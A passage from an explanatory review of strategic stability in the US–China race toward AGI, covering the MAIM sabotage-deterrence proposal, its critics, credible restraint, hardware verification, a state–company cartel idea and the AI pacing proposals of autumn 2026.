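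Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They want governments to discuss which projects they would find intolerable, agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses and open their projects to inspection. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. They expect the arrangement to last only some years, until states can move to something more stable and easier to verify.

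### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state cannot deter an activity it cannot detect. Automated research is also a very late place to draw the line, since it may be only a short step from a decisive advantage, and it arrives gradually. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on longer research tasks between March and October 2026, but a rival could not have identified a day when the company crossed a line. Inspections would help a state judge when sabotage was justified, but it might have to threaten sabotage to get them.

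Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also think deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weak because a grid failure would be obvious, while under MAIM a government may not know whether its rival has done anything at all.

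Sabotage might also do too little damage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company could rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds that the Stuxnet cyberweapon probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that most companies' security is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

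Destroying the largest American data centres would not stop the United States from training a strong model, because training one does not require a site that large. But it would slow research by large numbers of AI agents, and an intelligence explosion would probably need such research. MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a government that hoped to dominate the world. Delay could still prevent a monopoly. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that sets it back eight months ends its lead, unless the leader does similar damage in return.

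A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing model weights as a kind of sabotage, because it also narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals. Theft may address the commitment problem better than bombing, since the leader can rebuild a data centre but cannot take back a copied model.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government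 watches the other's AI projects with near paranoia and may attack because it misreads them.

Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. *Against racing to AGI* also finds that the risk of escalation rises under both deterrence and an unrestricted race. Their argument is a fair defence of the claim that states will be tempted to sabotage each other, but it gives weaker support to the advice to leave AI projects exposed to sabotage. Burdette and Demelash found that dispersed, hardened data centres make a preventive attack less likely, but Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a state with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

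### Making an attack look pointless

Karl Mueller addresses this dispute in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, where he describes three approaches a government could take to avert a preventive attack on its AI.

| Approach | What the government does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hides, hardens or duplicates its AI facilities, or destroys the attacker's weapons first | It pays most of the cost in advance, attackers can choose whatever is still exposed, and striking first may start a war |
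| Threaten and respond | Promises to punish an attacker | The threat is hard to believe for small attacks and hard to carry out if nobody knows who attacked |
| Reassure and reward | Shares technology, opens its projects to view or leaves them vulnerable | It can withdraw the benefits later, and its rival knows this |

Threatening to attack a rival's AI project in return would do little to deter a state that was losing the race, because that state might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy a better one. The leader would have to threaten something else, such as the rival's armed forces, but that threat would be harder to believe because carrying it out would be more dangerous. Fear can also overcome deterrence. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat over AGI might feel similarly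 desperate.

The approaches can also undermine each other, since a data centre cannot be both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that cause little conflict, such as backup facilities and better ways of identifying attackers. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he expects companies seeking investment to drown out such caution.

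*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts most weight on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' fast-changing AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race turns out, without trying to win it or slow it down. Its great advantage is that it needs no agreement with China. But it would not prevent an American monopoly, and protecting the AI industry from attack would also make it harder for China to stop. Beijing might see less chance of a successful attack but have just as much reason to fear a monopoly.

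Mazarr would add mutual pledges not to attack AI projects, better intelligence about rivals' progress and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr calls this plan Resilient Equilibrium. It assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, much of the commitment problem disappears, because states can compensate each other for small losses as they occur. If there were an intelligence explosion, a state that had fallen behind would have little reason to believe its rivals' pledges and would have to rely on its own defences, including its nuclear second strike.

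### Whether restraint could be credible

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could earn some trust by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival.

They see two obstacles. The United States might become so powerful that penalties which would restrain it today would no longer matter. Its intentions might also change, because a sincere government can lose an election or become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Past good behaviour is weak evidence against either danger, since no American government has ever had that much power.

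States often show that they are serious by making a sacrifice, but most kinds of sacrifice would not help here. An aggressive United States would have even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war, because it would expect to dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore make the same sacrifice to look peaceful. Patell and Guest conclude that the loss has to depend on whether the country keeps its promise. In their model, an aggressive state that would gain *V* by exploiting its advantage keeps its word only if it would lose at least *V* by breaking it. Damage to its reputation probably would not be enough. American voters might forgive a president for deceiving an enemy, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

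The United States might face a larger penalty for attacking its rivals if a large share of its AI chips were kept in a country it did not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. An American government with AGI might be rich enough to replace the chips or strong enough to take them back. Still, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which would be harder than striking the rival alone.

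Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, although Patell and Guest show that such a law could easily fail to cover one. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

The strongest measures would remove the option of attack. The United States might build AI systems that refused to help conquer other countries, or weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. A rival that was sure of these limits would have no reason to fear an attack. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it. A system that refused to design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that led to a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

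Patell and Guest are more hopeful about partial reassurance, because real governments will be unsure whether AGI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it and whether it would abuse it. Suppose China rates the harm from American domination at 10 and the harm from a preventive war at 2, so that it attacks if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. It puts the three probabilities at 50%, 60% and 80%, which multiply to 24%, so it attacks. If American restraint lowers the last probability to 60%, the product falls to 18% and China does not attack. If China were certain about the first two, restraint would have to lower the last one to 20% to prevent an attack.

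A modest amount of trust can therefore prevent a war, and it may need to last only until the rival catches up. But if an American breakthrough raised China's second estimate from 60% to 70%, the total would return to 21% and China would attack. Washington would have to become more reassuring as AGI came closer, when its own officials would probably be least willing to make concessions.

### Checking limits through hardware

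A rival would need to know that the AI systems it could see obeyed the agreed limits, and that there were no hidden ones. Ruling those out might mean tracking most of the large computing clusters in the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Inspectors would also learn which sites to attack, a difficulty that the Baruch Plan faced in 1946.

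Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious idea. These mechanisms on the chips would enforce agreed rules about what the chips could do. Patell and Guest report that the technology may take "several years" to develop. Two of its main proponents think it could also preserve a balance of power by holding back a country that would otherwise move far ahead in AI. Unlike a promise of restraint, which only makes a monopoly less frightening, this would prevent one.

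MIRI would set limits much earlier, on advanced chip factories or on the concentration of chips in data centres, because outsiders can see these more easily. The limits would delay AI's benefits too, and they would need constant tightening. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, and inspectors will have to watch much smaller data centres. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary for similar reasons.

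### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think trying to limit AI itself is hopeless. Civilian and military users rely on the same underlying models, so an inspector who saw enough to verify a limit would also see companies' secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections were more acceptable because inspecting a civilian power station reveals little about a country's armed forces.

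One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might run military systems on separate hardware or build in watermarks that inspectors could check. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to buy military AI from members. There is some precedent for making weapons easier to identify, though governments did it for other reasons. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in remote underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground.

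Companies might join an agreement to limit AGI in order to protect their sales. American chemical firms accepted the controls in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe describe would deliberately favour its members over everyone else. They think a scheme run by one dominant state would fail, and because their argument is about rivalry between the United States and China, the cartel would make little sense without China. They say it could work only if getting AGI first did not give a state a massive advantage in eliminating its rivals, and if nobody could keep a lead secret for long. The cartel might therefore help several AGI powers live together, but these conditions rule out the monopoly that states might fight over.

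### The proposals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period was 14 days.

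On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Three weeks earlier, governments and companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

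| Proposal | Support by early December 2026 | China's part | Effect on a monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call for a slowdown; Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked the November plan | American law would not bind Chinese companies | Would slow the leader but not stop it |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticised the suggested measure | Depends on whether Chinese laboratories join | Could let rivals catch up at each limit |
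| Paris Call | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; the United States, Google and Meta did not sign | Did not sign | Very little |

Amodei's waiting period would do the most to reduce the commitment problem, because it would slow the feedback behind an intelligence explosion and so make any shift in power more gradual. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, so three 90-day waits could use up the whole American lead if they halted American progress completely and China did not slow down. In practice the lead would shrink by less, since companies could keep improving their models in other ways.

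If chip controls held China back as much as Amodei hoped in 2025, American companies could wait and still get AGI first. The race would be slower, but Beijing would still be losing it. Sacks objected to the November plan for a different reason, calling it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

OpenAI's limits could do more to prevent a monopoly. If the leader had to stop at a limit for seven months, a rival seven months behind could catch up. But if the leader already had the necessary safeguards, it could move on at once and keep its lead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A foreign government also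 could not measure a model that a company kept secret.

China has not accepted any of these plans. On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The channel for talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May is narrower, but it includes the two governments most likely to fight over AGI. They could start there with Mazarr's proposed pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, which would need no new hardware. However, neither would have much reason to rely on the pledge if the other seemed close to a monopoly.
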